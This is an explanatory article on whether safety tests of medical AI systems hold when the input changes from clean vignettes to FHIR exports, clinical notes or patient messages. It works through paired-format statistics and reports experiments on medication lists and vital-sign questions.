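# Do Safety Tests of Medical AI Hold When the Input Format Changes?

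## How medical AI receives patient information, in tests and in use

Medical AI systems take in information about a patient and return a prediction or advice, such as a likely diagnosis, a warning that someone is deteriorating, or a suggested drug. The input format is the form in which the information arrives, which can be prose, a table, coded fields, an image or a signal. Researchers often test safety on short written cases that a doctor has composed or cleaned up. In use, hospitals and patients give the same systems exported records, hurried notes, phone messages and readings from watches. The test format is the input format used in a safety test, and the live format is the one the system receives in use. Published safety scores usually cover only the test format.

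### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient advice about diagnosis, urgency or treatment. *Clinical Decision Support*, on the US government's health IT website, applies the term to tools for patients and caregivers as well as those for doctors.

The simplest kind of medical AI is the risk score, which adds up points for a few measurements, such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, and alerts staff when the total passes a threshold. Image readers are neural networks trained on labelled X-rays, skin photographs or eye scans to estimate the probability that a disease is present. Large language models such as ChatGPT take in text and write text in response, so one model can summarise a chart, suggest a diagnosis and answer a patient's questions.

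Some of these systems need input in a more fixed format than others. A risk score needs the potassium result in the potassium field, and if the field is empty, the software typically reports an error or fills in a default value. A language model will write a fluent answer whether it is given a discharge letter, a table or half a sentence. A reader may not be able to tell from the answer that the input was quite unlike anything in the safety test.

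### What a safety test measures

Accuracy tests measure how often a system is right, while safety tests assess what would happen to the patient if someone followed its output. The main result is usually a harm rate, the share of cases in which following the output would be unsafe for the patient. Other tests count narrower failures, such as under-triage and omissions. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack. An omission means leaving out something important, such as a drug the patient is taking. Some researchers also plant a false statement in the input, such as an invented allergy, and count how often the system accepts it and elaborates on it.

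In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of this sort from 100 cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice. Doctors rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, including the harm of not taking them. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a reader to catch because incomplete advice can look finished.

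Explicit tests of harm are still uncommon. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reviewed 247 evaluations from a search in January 2025. Of these, 143 measured accuracy and 23 measured control of harmful information.

Five statistics appear throughout this literature, and one example can illustrate all of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous potassium level and that a system flags 30 patients, 15 of them correctly.

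- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the system leaves alone, here 965 of 980, or 98.5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is sensitivity under another name, common when the task is to produce a list, such as every drug a patient takes.
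- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.60 here.

Plain F1 treats a false alarm and a missed emergency as equally bad. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted errors by severity before calculating it.

### The main input formats

A vignette is a short patient case written for teaching or testing. It typically gives age, history, symptoms and results in order, and ends with a question.

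An electronic health record, the digital record of a patient's care, contains information in several formats. Clinicians type free-text notes, which often contain abbreviations and passages copied from earlier visits. Coded entries replace words with identifiers from standard lists, such as ICD-10 for diagnoses, RxNorm for drugs in the United States, and LOINC for laboratory tests. Software commonly moves records between systems using FHIR, a standard for structured health data. Systems often send FHIR data as JSON, a notation that puts labelled fields inside nested brackets.

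A language model reads text, so a program must first convert the structured data into a string, a step called serialisation. The program might pass on the raw JSON, create a table or write sentences. It must also choose which entries to send, from perhaps thousands.

Messages from patients are informal and leave out whatever the patient did not think was relevant. Device data ranges from a raw signal, such as the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), to a phone's daily summary of steps, sleep and heart rate.

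### One patient, four versions

Consider an invented patient who takes several drugs and has a dangerously high potassium. As a vignette, her case might read:

> A 74-year-old woman with heart failure and chronic kidney disease has felt weak for two days. She takes ramipril and spironolactone. Two weeks ago she stopped taking furosemide, and three days ago she started trimethoprim for a urinary infection. Her potassium this morning is 6.7 mmol/L (normal range 3.5 to 5.3). A month ago it was 4.9. What should happen next?

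Potassium at this level can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill, so she needs an ECG and hospital treatment the same day. Ramipril, spironolactone and trimethoprim all tend to raise potassium. Furosemide lowers it, so stopping furosemide probably raised it further. The vignette gives all these facts in order and includes nothing irrelevant, so its author has already done much of the diagnosis by choosing what to include.

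Here are two entries from the same patient's record in FHIR, trimmed for length:

```json
{ "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "2823-3" } ] },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-12T08:40:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 6.7, "unit": "mmol/L" } }

{ "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "authoredOn": "2024-11-05",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "furosemide 40 mg" } }
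```

This version gives the exact time of the blood test and an explicit unit. It identifies potassium only by its LOINC code, 2823-3, although many exports add a readable name. The furosemide entry could easily mislead a reader into thinking she still takes the tablets, but "active" means only that nobody has cancelled the prescription. Her weakness is missing unless someone coded it, and the earlier result of 4.9 is in a separate entry that the serialising program may not include.

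A doctor's note about her might look like this:

> 74F HFrEF CKD3b. Weak 2/7. On ACEi, spiro, furos. D4 trimeth for UTI. K 6.7 (4.9 Feb) ?haemolysed. Rpt U&E, ECG.

Only the note includes "?haemolysed", which means the doctor wonders whether blood cells burst in the sample tube and leaked potassium, which would make the result falsely high. The note also repeats the error about furosemide, presumably from the drug list. It omits units and uses "2/7", British shorthand for two days, which a reader from elsewhere could mistake for a date.

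Then there is the patient herself, typing on a phone:

> hi, on antibiotics since monday for a water infection and my legs have gone like jelly. stopped the water tablet a while back, was up all night with it. app says potassium 6.7 in red?? is it the bananas

Only the vignette and this message include the fact that she stopped a drug. But "water tablet" could mean furosemide, which lowers potassium, or spironolactone, which raises it, and she doesn't mention her kidneys or her heart. The missing unit is harmless here because 6.7 mmol/L and 6.7 mEq/L are the same amount of potassium. It would matter a great deal for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, because 1.9 mg/dL and 168 µmol/L are the same result. A connected watch might add her average heart rate for the week, which could be normal even if her heart had been dangerously slow for a spell in the past hour.

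Every type of failure that safety tests count could occur in this case. A system would under-triage her if it told her to eat fewer bananas and see a doctor next week. It would make a serious omission if it advised stopping trimethoprim without mentioning an ECG, and it would accept false information from the record if it planned her treatment around furosemide.

### Why tests use tidy cases

Privacy is one reason a test may use rewritten cases instead of real patient notes, which can identify people even after names are removed. Wu and colleagues started from a pool of 4,356 real consultations. Physicians rewrote the selected ones, keeping the clinical problem but changing the wording and details such as exact ages, laboratory values and drug lists, so that nobody could trace a case to its patient.

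Expert time is another constraint. The same test needed 12,747 ratings from 29 physicians, about 127 per case. A research team would quickly run out of specialists if it repeated this for each layout in which a hospital exports its records.

The third reason, probably the hardest to avoid, is that a test needs a known right answer. A vignette writer can arrange the facts so that experts agree on what to do. A real chart shows only what the doctors did, which may have been wrong or based on something nobody wrote down. For NOHARM, specialists had to approve both the case and its recommendations, and in 61% of cases reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. This review makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes some of the gaps that make live records hazardous.

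*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent broad count. Of 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 simulated scenarios and 1,704 exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the studies with real data were prospective randomised trials. The often-cited figure of 5% for studies using real patient data comes from an older review in *JAMA*, reported by Inside Precision Medicine. The two reviews covered different sets of studies and may have defined "real patient data" differently, so the higher recent figure is weak evidence that practice has improved.

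Reviews of single specialties report figures similar to the newer one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies (24%) used real patient data, and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that 21 of 31 studies relied on synthetic vignettes or curated cases. The reviewers thought this might overstate the models' performance, because such cases leave out ambiguity and incomplete documentation.

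Even 23% probably overstates how much testing uses the input format that models receive in practice, because a study can draw on real patients and still give the model a doctor's clean summary of them.

### Connected records in ChatGPT

On 23 July 2026 OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, on both free and paid plans. A small group of early users had been able to do so since January, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Connecting a record is optional, so ChatGPT now receives some typed questions alone and others with years of coded history. OpenAI warns users that a medication "may remain listed after you stop taking it", which is the furosemide problem, and asks them to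 correct such entries. *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* reports that Anthropic's Claude can also read users' laboratory results, health records and wearable data with their consent.

OpenAI states that physicians tested the feature with connected data before release, but its launch announcement gives no figures from that work. It did publish figures for the hospital version, which since September has been able to read records held in Epic, a widely used record system. In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, leaving roughly 40 ratings that did not. This test is closer to the live format than any vignette, but OpenAI did not explain there what made a response unsafe or whether the charts belonged to real patients. Hospitals also do some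 checking during set-up. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* instructs them to try the FHIR connection on synthetic test records first. This can show that data flows correctly, but it gives little evidence of how the model handles outdated records, such as a drug list last updated in 2024.

### Form, facts and patients

A system may score well on vignettes and badly on hospital records for at least three different reasons, though people tend to attribute the gap to "messy data".

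The same facts may arrive in another format. If someone moves every fact from the vignette above into a table and the advice changes from "go to hospital now" to "book an appointment", the cause is how the model handles layout. Such effects can be large. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, found that the choice of serialisation changed one small model's F1 by up to 19 points.

Or the conversion may have lost or added facts. If the export omits that the patient stopped furosemide, a careful doctor reading it would go wrong too, and a better model would not necessarily help. Someone has to repair the export or ask the patient. Summaries written by people also change the facts, usually in ways that make the model's task easier. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave several models the records of 80 patients with a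 narrowed heart valve and asked which of two operations each patient should have. The models read either the original reports, including discharge letters and scans, or summaries that the researchers had filled in from a template, with each relevant characteristic confirmed, denied or given a value. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the hospital's specialists ranged across models from −0.47 to 0.22 on the original reports, and from −0.02 to 0.63 on summaries with treatment guidelines added to the prompt. The models are old now (GPT-4o was among the newer ones), but the study's design matters more here. The patients stayed the same, but the summaries changed the layout, removed distracting text and explicitly denied characteristics that the reports had not mentioned, all at once, so the result cannot show which of those changes helped.

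Finally, the patients may differ. Vignettes favour clear and dramatic illness, while a live service sees mostly minor complaints and a few emergencies. This difference in case mix (the kinds of patients in a sample and their proportions) can change a score even when the format stays the same. The potassium alarm described earlier has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98.5%. About half its alarms are correct when 20 in 1,000 patients have the problem, but more than 90% are correct in a test set where 200 in 1,000 have it. A hospital that bought the system because of the higher figure could blame its record format for the larger share of false alarms, when the cause is that fewer of its patients have the problem.

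## When a result in one format supports a conclusion about another

A hospital that has a system's harm rate for vignettes may want the rate for its own exported records. It can ask clinicians to grade the system's answers to those records, or it can work out how far the rate for records could be from the rate for vignettes. The second method requires less grading but more assumptions.

### The gap as a sum of assumptions

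Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, start from the difference between a model's performance in live use and its performance on a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. They write this difference as an approximate sum:

> live performance − benchmark performance ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₖ

Each Γ (gamma) term corresponds to one assumption that the benchmark makes about live use, such as "the history is complete" or "the user asks one question and stops". The term is the change in performance when researchers relax that assumption, which means replacing the benchmark's condition with the live one. It is close to zero if the assumption holds.

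Task assumptions concern the exchange between user and model, including who writes the question and whether there is any back-and-forth. Researchers can test these assumptions with a sample of live exchanges. The null hypothesis is that prompt-response pairs have the same distribution in the benchmark and in live use. Researchers can also run the model under the live condition and measure how much its score drops.

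Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model answers, and a better benchmark cannot show whether they hold. One is that patients follow the advice. The same group's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) gives the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis and ends up no better off than if the diagnosis had been wrong. Another assumption is that a convenient measure tracks the outcome that matters. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers preferred notes written with a model's help but became no better at deciding which patients to test for diseases such as malaria. Testing an outcome assumption requires a behavioural experiment, a randomised trial or earlier evidence that links the measure to the outcome.

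Input format is a task assumption in this scheme, but the formal test suits it poorly. A FHIR export and a vignette have different distributions, so the null hypothesis is false before anyone collects data. It is more useful to ask whether the difference changes what happens to patients. Raman and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient, because someone still has to judge whether the comparison covered the right features.

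The sum is only approximate because the size of each term depends on the order in which researchers relax the assumptions. Suppose a system has a harm rate of 2% on vignettes and 5% on the same patients in the hospital's export format. On live patients, the rate is 4% when their cases are written up as vignettes and 12% in the export format, perhaps because sicker patients have longer records. If the researchers change the format first, format accounts for 3 points of the 10-point increase from 2% to 12%, and case mix accounts for 7. If they change the case mix first, case mix accounts for 2 points and format for 8.

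Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) handle this in *Why did the Model Fail?* by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it assigns 5.5 points to format and 4.5 to case mix. These add up to the full 10 points, but a hospital should be careful about acting on them, because fixing the format while the case mix stayed the same would recover 8 points, not 5.5.

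Raman and colleagues use the terms only as a rough ranking of which assumptions to test first. An assumption whose term is large in several orders is probably important. They worked through one example, a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public consulted chatbots, and warn that its numbers may not apply elsewhere.

### The same patients in two formats

A paired format test gives the system the same patients in both formats, which removes case mix as an explanation. Every patient then falls into one of four groups. The output may be safe in both formats or harmful in both. Let *b* be the share of patients for whom it is safe in the test format and harmful in the live one, and *c* the share for whom it is harmful in the test format and safe in the live one. Finally, let *h* be the share for whom it is harmful in both. Then:

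> test harm rate = h + c
>
> live harm rate = h + b
>
> live harm rate − test harm rate = b − c

The discordance rate is *b* + *c*, the share of patients whose safety verdict differs between the formats. Neither *b* nor *c* can be negative, so the gap between the two harm rates cannot exceed the discordance rate. The table shows two invented systems, with counts per 1,000 patients.

| | System A | System B |
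|---|---|---|
| Safe in both formats | 930 | 960 |
| Safe in test format, harmful in live format (b) | 50 | 20 |
| Harmful in test format, safe in live format (c) | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful in both formats (h) | 10 | 0 |
| Test harm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Live harm rate | 6% | 2% |
| Discordance rate | 6% | 4% |

For system A, the test harm rate (2%) and the discordance rate (6%) are enough to conclude that the live harm rate is between 4% and 8%. Only 2% of patients had a harmful output in the test, so at most 2% can have switched from harmful to safe, and at least 4% must have switched from safe to harmful.

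System B has the same harm rate in both formats, but the verdict differs between formats for 4% of patients. The vignette test identified none of the patients System B would harm in live use. A hospital that used the vignette results to decide which kinds of patient need extra checks would check the wrong people.

The same arithmetic is standard in studies that compare two diagnostic tests on one group of patients. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) states that two tests' sensitivities cannot differ by more than the share of diseased patients on whom the tests disagree. It also recommends pairing where feasible, because comparing each patient with themselves reduces random variation. The gain can be modest when harm is rare. For system A, 1,000 pairs would give a standard error of 0.76 points on the difference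 in harm rates, compared with 0.87 for two separate groups of 1,000 patients.

The usual significance test for paired yes/no results is McNemar's, which *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* describes in several versions. It uses only the discordant pairs and tests whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. In 300 pairs, system A would be expected to produce 15 changes for the worse and 3 for the better, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.008. System B would be expected to produce 6 of each, which gives a p-value of 1. That p-value would be correct, because the test only measures evidence of a difference between the rates, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the format affected no individual case. A paired study should therefore report *b* and *c* separately.

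### Random variation between runs

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so some discordance is not caused by format. System B's discordance could be an example. If every patient had a 2% chance of a harmful output on every run, whatever the format, then *b* and *c* would each be 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%. The discordance rate would be 3.9% with no format effect.

To check this, researchers can run the same format twice and count how many verdicts change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions changed the answers of closed commercial models about as often as asking again with the options in the same order. GPT-6 Luna was the only one of these models whose answers clearly changed more often with shuffling than with repetition. Without the repeat, researchers would have attributed changes that were mostly chance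 to the order of the options.

Chance variation increases b + c, which loosens the limit on the gap between harm rates but does not invalidate it. The limit is valid without the repeat, which is for finding out whether changing the format would help.

### Why equal accuracy is not equal safety

System B's pattern also occurs in real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of nonsense words in front of exam and factual questions. They asked each question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without. Across four question sets, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points. On the 10% of questions where its accuracy fell most, it fell by between 4 and 12 points, after correction for random variation. On one set, the older GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26 points on the worst-affected 10% of questions and by 2 points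 on average. The averages changed less because gains on other questions offset most of the losses.

The format change hurt performance on different questions in different models, and the average correlation between models was zero on the two question sets for which the paper gives a figure. A hospital's list of patients put at risk by a format change would therefore probably be out of date as soon as it changed models. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it. Newer models have since replaced both models, and the questions were not clinical cases, so the effect may differ in size in current medical systems.

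*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found the same pattern after a different kind of change, compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression usually changed the model's accuracy by 2% or less, but 5% or more of its answers could switch between right and wrong.

Average scores can also fall on medical cases. For NOHARM, specialists picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that changed how the case looked but should not have changed the advice. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse on the altered cases. Most of these changes presumably added or edited facts, so this is evidence about irrelevant detail more than about layout. It does suggest that *b* is often larger than *c* when irrelevant detail is added to a case.

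Two formats with equal accuracy could still differ in safety, even if no answer changed from right to wrong, because accuracy, like plain F1, doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A triage system might be right for 90% of patients in both formats, but its errors might be unnecessary trips to hospital in the test format and patients with heart attacks sent home in the live one.

### What zero failures prove

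Suppose clinicians grade the system's outputs for 300 patients in the test format and find no harmful ones. The true harm rate could still be above zero. If the rate were π, the chance of 300 safe outputs would be (1 − π)^300, which falls to 2.5% when π is about 1.2%. So the upper limit on the harm rate in the test format is about 1.2%, with 97.5% confidence.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the general formula for the limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where *n* is the number of patients and α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.025. They developed it for early drug trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless just because a small study found no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut 3/n for 95% confidence and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the study looked for harm.

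Now suppose someone takes another random sample of 300 patients, gives the system each patient's data in both formats, and finds that the recommendation never changes. By the same formula, recommendations change for at most about 1.2% of patients, again with 97.5% confidence. A patient whose recommendation stays the same cannot move from safe to harmful, so *b* is also at most about 1.2%. The live harm rate equals the test harm rate plus *b* − *c*, so it is at most about 2.4%. Each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, and the hospital can have 95% confidence in the 2.4% limit.

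This can save clinicians a lot of time, because checking whether two recommendations match doesn't require knowing the right treatment. Clinicians grade the first 300 outputs. A program or a trained assistant then compares the pairs and sends clinicians only those that differ. If a clinician judges both versions of a differing pair safe, the count of harmful changes is still zero and the limit on *b* stays at 1.2%. For five export layouts, the hospital would need 300 graded outputs and 1,500 comparisons, instead of 1,500 graded outputs. The comparison has to be strict. For example, two answers that both say "treat the high potassium" do not match if only one includes an ECG.

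For a single format, it may be better to grade the live outputs directly. Three hundred safe live outputs would give a limit of about 1.0% with 95% confidence, much tighter than 2.4%. The paired route also requires someone to produce both versions of each patient. Converting vignettes to FHIR is easy but produces records without the clutter of real ones, while converting real records to vignettes takes a clinician's time.

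Both samples must also match the live case mix. The formula assumes that patients are independent and randomly sampled from the population the hospital wants to draw conclusions about. A set of 300 textbook cases does not meet that condition.

A properly random sample creates a different problem, because it contains few emergencies. If 20 in 1,000 patients have an emergency, a sample of 300 will include about six. If the system fails in none of those six, the upper limit on its failure rate in emergencies is still 46%, so the overall limit of 1.2% is compatible with a system that fails in nearly half of all emergencies. A hospital should probably test extra emergencies and report them separately.

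Raman and colleagues argue that testing task assumptions is practical because it takes only a few samples from live use. That seems right for large drops in accuracy, but it is too optimistic for rare harm, because 30 safe outputs in a row still leave an upper limit of almost 10% on the harm rate. To lower the combined limit in the example from 2.4% to 1%, the hospital would need about 740 graded outputs and 740 pairs, all without a failure.

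### Judging the output against the patient

This arithmetic assumes that "harmful" means harmful to the actual patient. A patient might have a chest infection and a penicillin allergy, both mentioned in the vignette. FHIR stores allergies in a separate type of entry from drugs and test results, and the program that prepares the text for the model might skip that type. If the model then recommended amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, it could kill the patient, yet a doctor who saw only the exported text would call the answer reasonable.

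If graders work from the exported text, they will mark this output as safe. The patient will then count as safe in both formats, and the discordance rate will not include the kind of failure that the paired test should catch. Graders therefore need a verified account of the patient that does not depend on either version. They can also record a second verdict on whether the answer was reasonable given the text, which helps show whether to repair the export or the model.

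Comparing recommendations has the same weakness. If someone makes the tidy version from the faulty export, neither version will mention the allergy. The system will recommend amoxicillin both times, so the pair will match. The 2.4% limit would then be invalid, because the 300 graded vignettes included allergies and the "test format" half of the pairs did not.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make a similar distinction for scans. They treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy. When a hospital changes its scanner, the patient stays the same but the relation between anatomy and image changes. They call this change acquisition shift. A change of record format works in much the same way, with the text as the measurement.

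Input format complicates the division between task and outcome assumptions. Records of the exchanges can show that a recommendation changed, but not that the change was harmful. Raman and colleagues accept that some assumptions need both task and outcome data, and assumptions about input format appear to be among them.

### Distribution shift

Acquisition shift is one form of distribution shift, the general term for a difference between the data used to develop or test a model and the data it meets in use. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe four basic types, where X is the model's input and Y is what it should predict:

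- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation from X to Y does not, as when a model developed on younger patients meets older ones.
- In concept shift, the same inputs come to mean something different, for example after a change in treatment.
- In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it.
- In anti-causal feature shift, the disease is as common as before but appears differently in the data, for example because of new imaging equipment.

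A pure change of format is closest to the last type, and a change in case mix usually involves the first or third. Analysts can often correct for a change in case mix by reweighting the test results, counting some patients more heavily until the sample resembles the live population. Reweighting doesn't work for a change of format, because no weighting of vignettes will produce a FHIR export. Butler and colleagues give an invented example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different readings. Reweighting does not help there, and the right solution is to calibrate the measurements.

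There is also a general limit on how much worse a model can do on new data, due to Ben-David and colleagues. In the form printed in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it is:

> error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + β

The divergence measures how well the class of models under study can distinguish the two sets of data. It is of little use for prose and JSON, because a flexible model can tell them apart perfectly. The divergence can then reach its maximum of 2, and the limit on the error exceeds 100%. The paired limit can be much tighter because it is based on one model's outputs for matched patients, regardless of how different the inputs look.

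The last term, β, is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on the two sets of data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that if β is large, no model does well on both sets, even when the divergence is zero. An export that drops allergies makes β large because the text no longer contains information that any model would need.

Records can change even when the software does not. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) studies changes in clinical practice that alter what information staff record and when. If a hospital stops measuring potassium routinely and tests only patients who worry the doctors, a missing result, which used to mean very little, becomes a sign of good health. The hospital would then need new pairs, even though its patients and export program had not changed.

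## Experiments that present the same record in different forms

A paired format test is easiest to interpret when both versions of a patient's record contain the same facts. Software can easily produce such pairs from structured data, and several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly with models that anyone can download and run. They measured accuracy on narrow tasks, such as listing a patient's drugs or counting episodes of fast heart rate, not harm rates. These tasks still matter for safety because a doctor or a model may base later advice on the list or the count.

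### Drug lists in four layouts

Hospital staff list a patient's current drugs at admission, transfer and discharge. This is called medication reconciliation. Pator tested how well language models could write this list from FHIR data. The 200 patients came from Synthea, a program that simulates patients and their records. Each had at least ten years of prescriptions and between 1 and 16 active drugs, with a median of five. Synthea adds an entry for every refill, so someone who has taken a few drugs for decades can have hundreds of entries.

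Pator's software wrote out each record in four ways:

- Raw JSON kept the nested FHIR entries, minus administrative fields.
- The table had one row per entry, in date order, with a column for status.
- The narrative had one sentence per entry, with active drugs first under the heading "Currently active medications".
- The timeline had one line per entry, in date order, with the date, status and drug name.

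The models were instructed to list every drug whose status was "active", with names exactly as they appeared in the record. A name counted as correct only if it matched the record character for character, and an answer scored zero if the scoring software could not read it as a list. Five open models each processed every patient in every layout, for a total of 4,000 runs. The table shows the average F1 for four of them and, in brackets, the number of patients out of 200 whose list was perfect. Model sizes such as 7B give the number of parameters in billions.

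| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.636 (75) | 0.683 (64) | 0.701 (66) | 0.644 (61) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 (87) | 0.875 (122) | 0.915 (153) | 0.859 (112) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 (138) | 0.925 (147) | 0.947 (173) | 0.923 (144) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 (196) | 0.987 (194) | 0.985 (197) | 0.874 (174) |

The fifth model, BioMistral-7B, is a version of Mistral with extra training on medical papers. It scored zero in every layout, mostly because it produced garbled text or repeated its instructions.

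Changing the input from raw JSON to narrative raised Mistral-7B's F1 by 19 points and the number of patients with a perfect list by 66. If a perfect list counts as the safe verdict, the discordance rate was therefore at least 33%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was at most 3.5%, because only four patients had an imperfect list from JSON and only three from the narrative.

### What produced the 19 points

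The narrative's heading identified the active drugs, while the other layouts left the model to read the status of each entry. This could make the comparison unfair, but the table and the timeline help check for that because neither had a heading and both mixed current and past drugs in date order. Mistral-7B still scored 15 points higher on the table than on JSON and 13 points higher on the timeline, so the heading probably explains only a few of the 19 points it gained on the narrative. The heading may explain most of the gain for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.9 points higher on the narrative than on JSON but only 0.7 points higher on the table. A JSON version with the active drugs sorted to the top would settle the question, but Pator did not test one.

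Raw JSON also had an advantage, because Pator capped it at 100 entries per patient to save space, while the other layouts included the full history. The capped records kept every active drug and filled the remaining places with the most recent past ones. Even so, 13 of the JSON records were longer than the 32,000 tokens that Mistral-7B was designed to read. The excess length explains at most 6.5 points of the gap, assuming the model failed completely on those 13 and would otherwise have got them all right. The rest must come from something else about JSON, such as its nesting or the amount of punctuation between drug names.

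The results for the smallest and largest models depend heavily on answers that software could not read. Phi-3.5-mini gave 33 unreadable answers to JSON and 7 to the narrative. Among its readable answers, the average F1 was about 0.76 on JSON and 0.73 on the narrative, so the narrative mainly helped it produce readable lists. The unreadable answers may have been for harder patients, so excluding them may inflate JSON's score. Llama-3.3-70B gave three unreadable answers to the narrative, and its other 197 lists were all perfect. Pator recommends raw JSON for models of 70B and above, but JSON scored higher with Llama only because of those three answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

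Llama-3.3-70B's fall to 0.874 on the timeline looks like a scoring problem. Pator attributes it to difficulty in reasoning about time, but every line of the timeline showed whether the drug was active, so the model did not have to work anything out from the dates. The model also scored perfectly for 174 patients, zero for 25 and in between for only one, whereas a model that misjudged some drugs would usually get the others right. Pator also found that most of the 73 names marked wrong were correct drugs with a code attached, such as "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 314076)". The timeline had the name and code together in one field, and the model had been instructed to give names exactly as they appeared.

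### Missing drugs and invented drugs

Precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and layout, and equal to it in the other five. The models left out active drugs more often than they listed drugs that did not belong. On raw JSON, Mistral-7B missed about a third of the average patient's active drugs. It missed hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure tablet, in 34 of the 53 patients with an active prescription for it.

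As with incomplete advice, omissions from a drug list are hard to notice, so they are usually more dangerous than invented entries. A pharmacist can look up a listed drug and cross it out if the patient doesn't take it, but finding a missing drug means reading the whole record, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. If the omission goes unnoticed, the patient might go home without a drug they need, or a doctor might prescribe something that interacts with the missing drug. An invented entry can sometimes be worse, for example if it leads a patient to restart a blood thinner that a surgeon had stopped.

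Patients with the most drugs had the least complete lists. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for those with 11. The length of the history made no difference, so the model probably had trouble writing out long lists. Llama-3.3-70B had almost perfect recall up to 16 drugs.

These scores measure how accurately the status field was copied. A list with a perfect score for the patient with high potassium would still include the furosemide she no longer takes. Synthea's records also lack the typing errors, missing fields and local codes found in real ones. Pator therefore expects lower scores on hospital data, although looser matching of names would raise them.

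### Vital signs in fields, sentences and notes

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, kept patients' numbers the same and changed the words around them. They took vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, with 1 to 50 sets of readings per patient. Software wrote these out in three forms: JSON-like fields, the same sentence with each set's numbers filled in, and note-style text. For the note-style text, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to find vital signs in a public collection of patient notes, extracted the passages around them, and replaced the numbers with those of the MIMIC-IV patients. The wording could therefore change from one set of readings to the next, such as from a string of abbreviations to a full sentence.

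The researchers asked 17 models four kinds of question. Retrieval questions require finding one reading at a given time, and arithmetic questions require a simple calculation. Comparison questions are about when a reading was highest or lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold. Counting questions are about how often something happened, such as a fast heart rate. The table shows the percentage of comparison and counting questions that five of the models answered correctly.

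| Model | Comparison: fields | Comparison: fixed sentences | Comparison: note-style | Counting: fields | Counting: fixed sentences | Counting: note-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7 | 95.0 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
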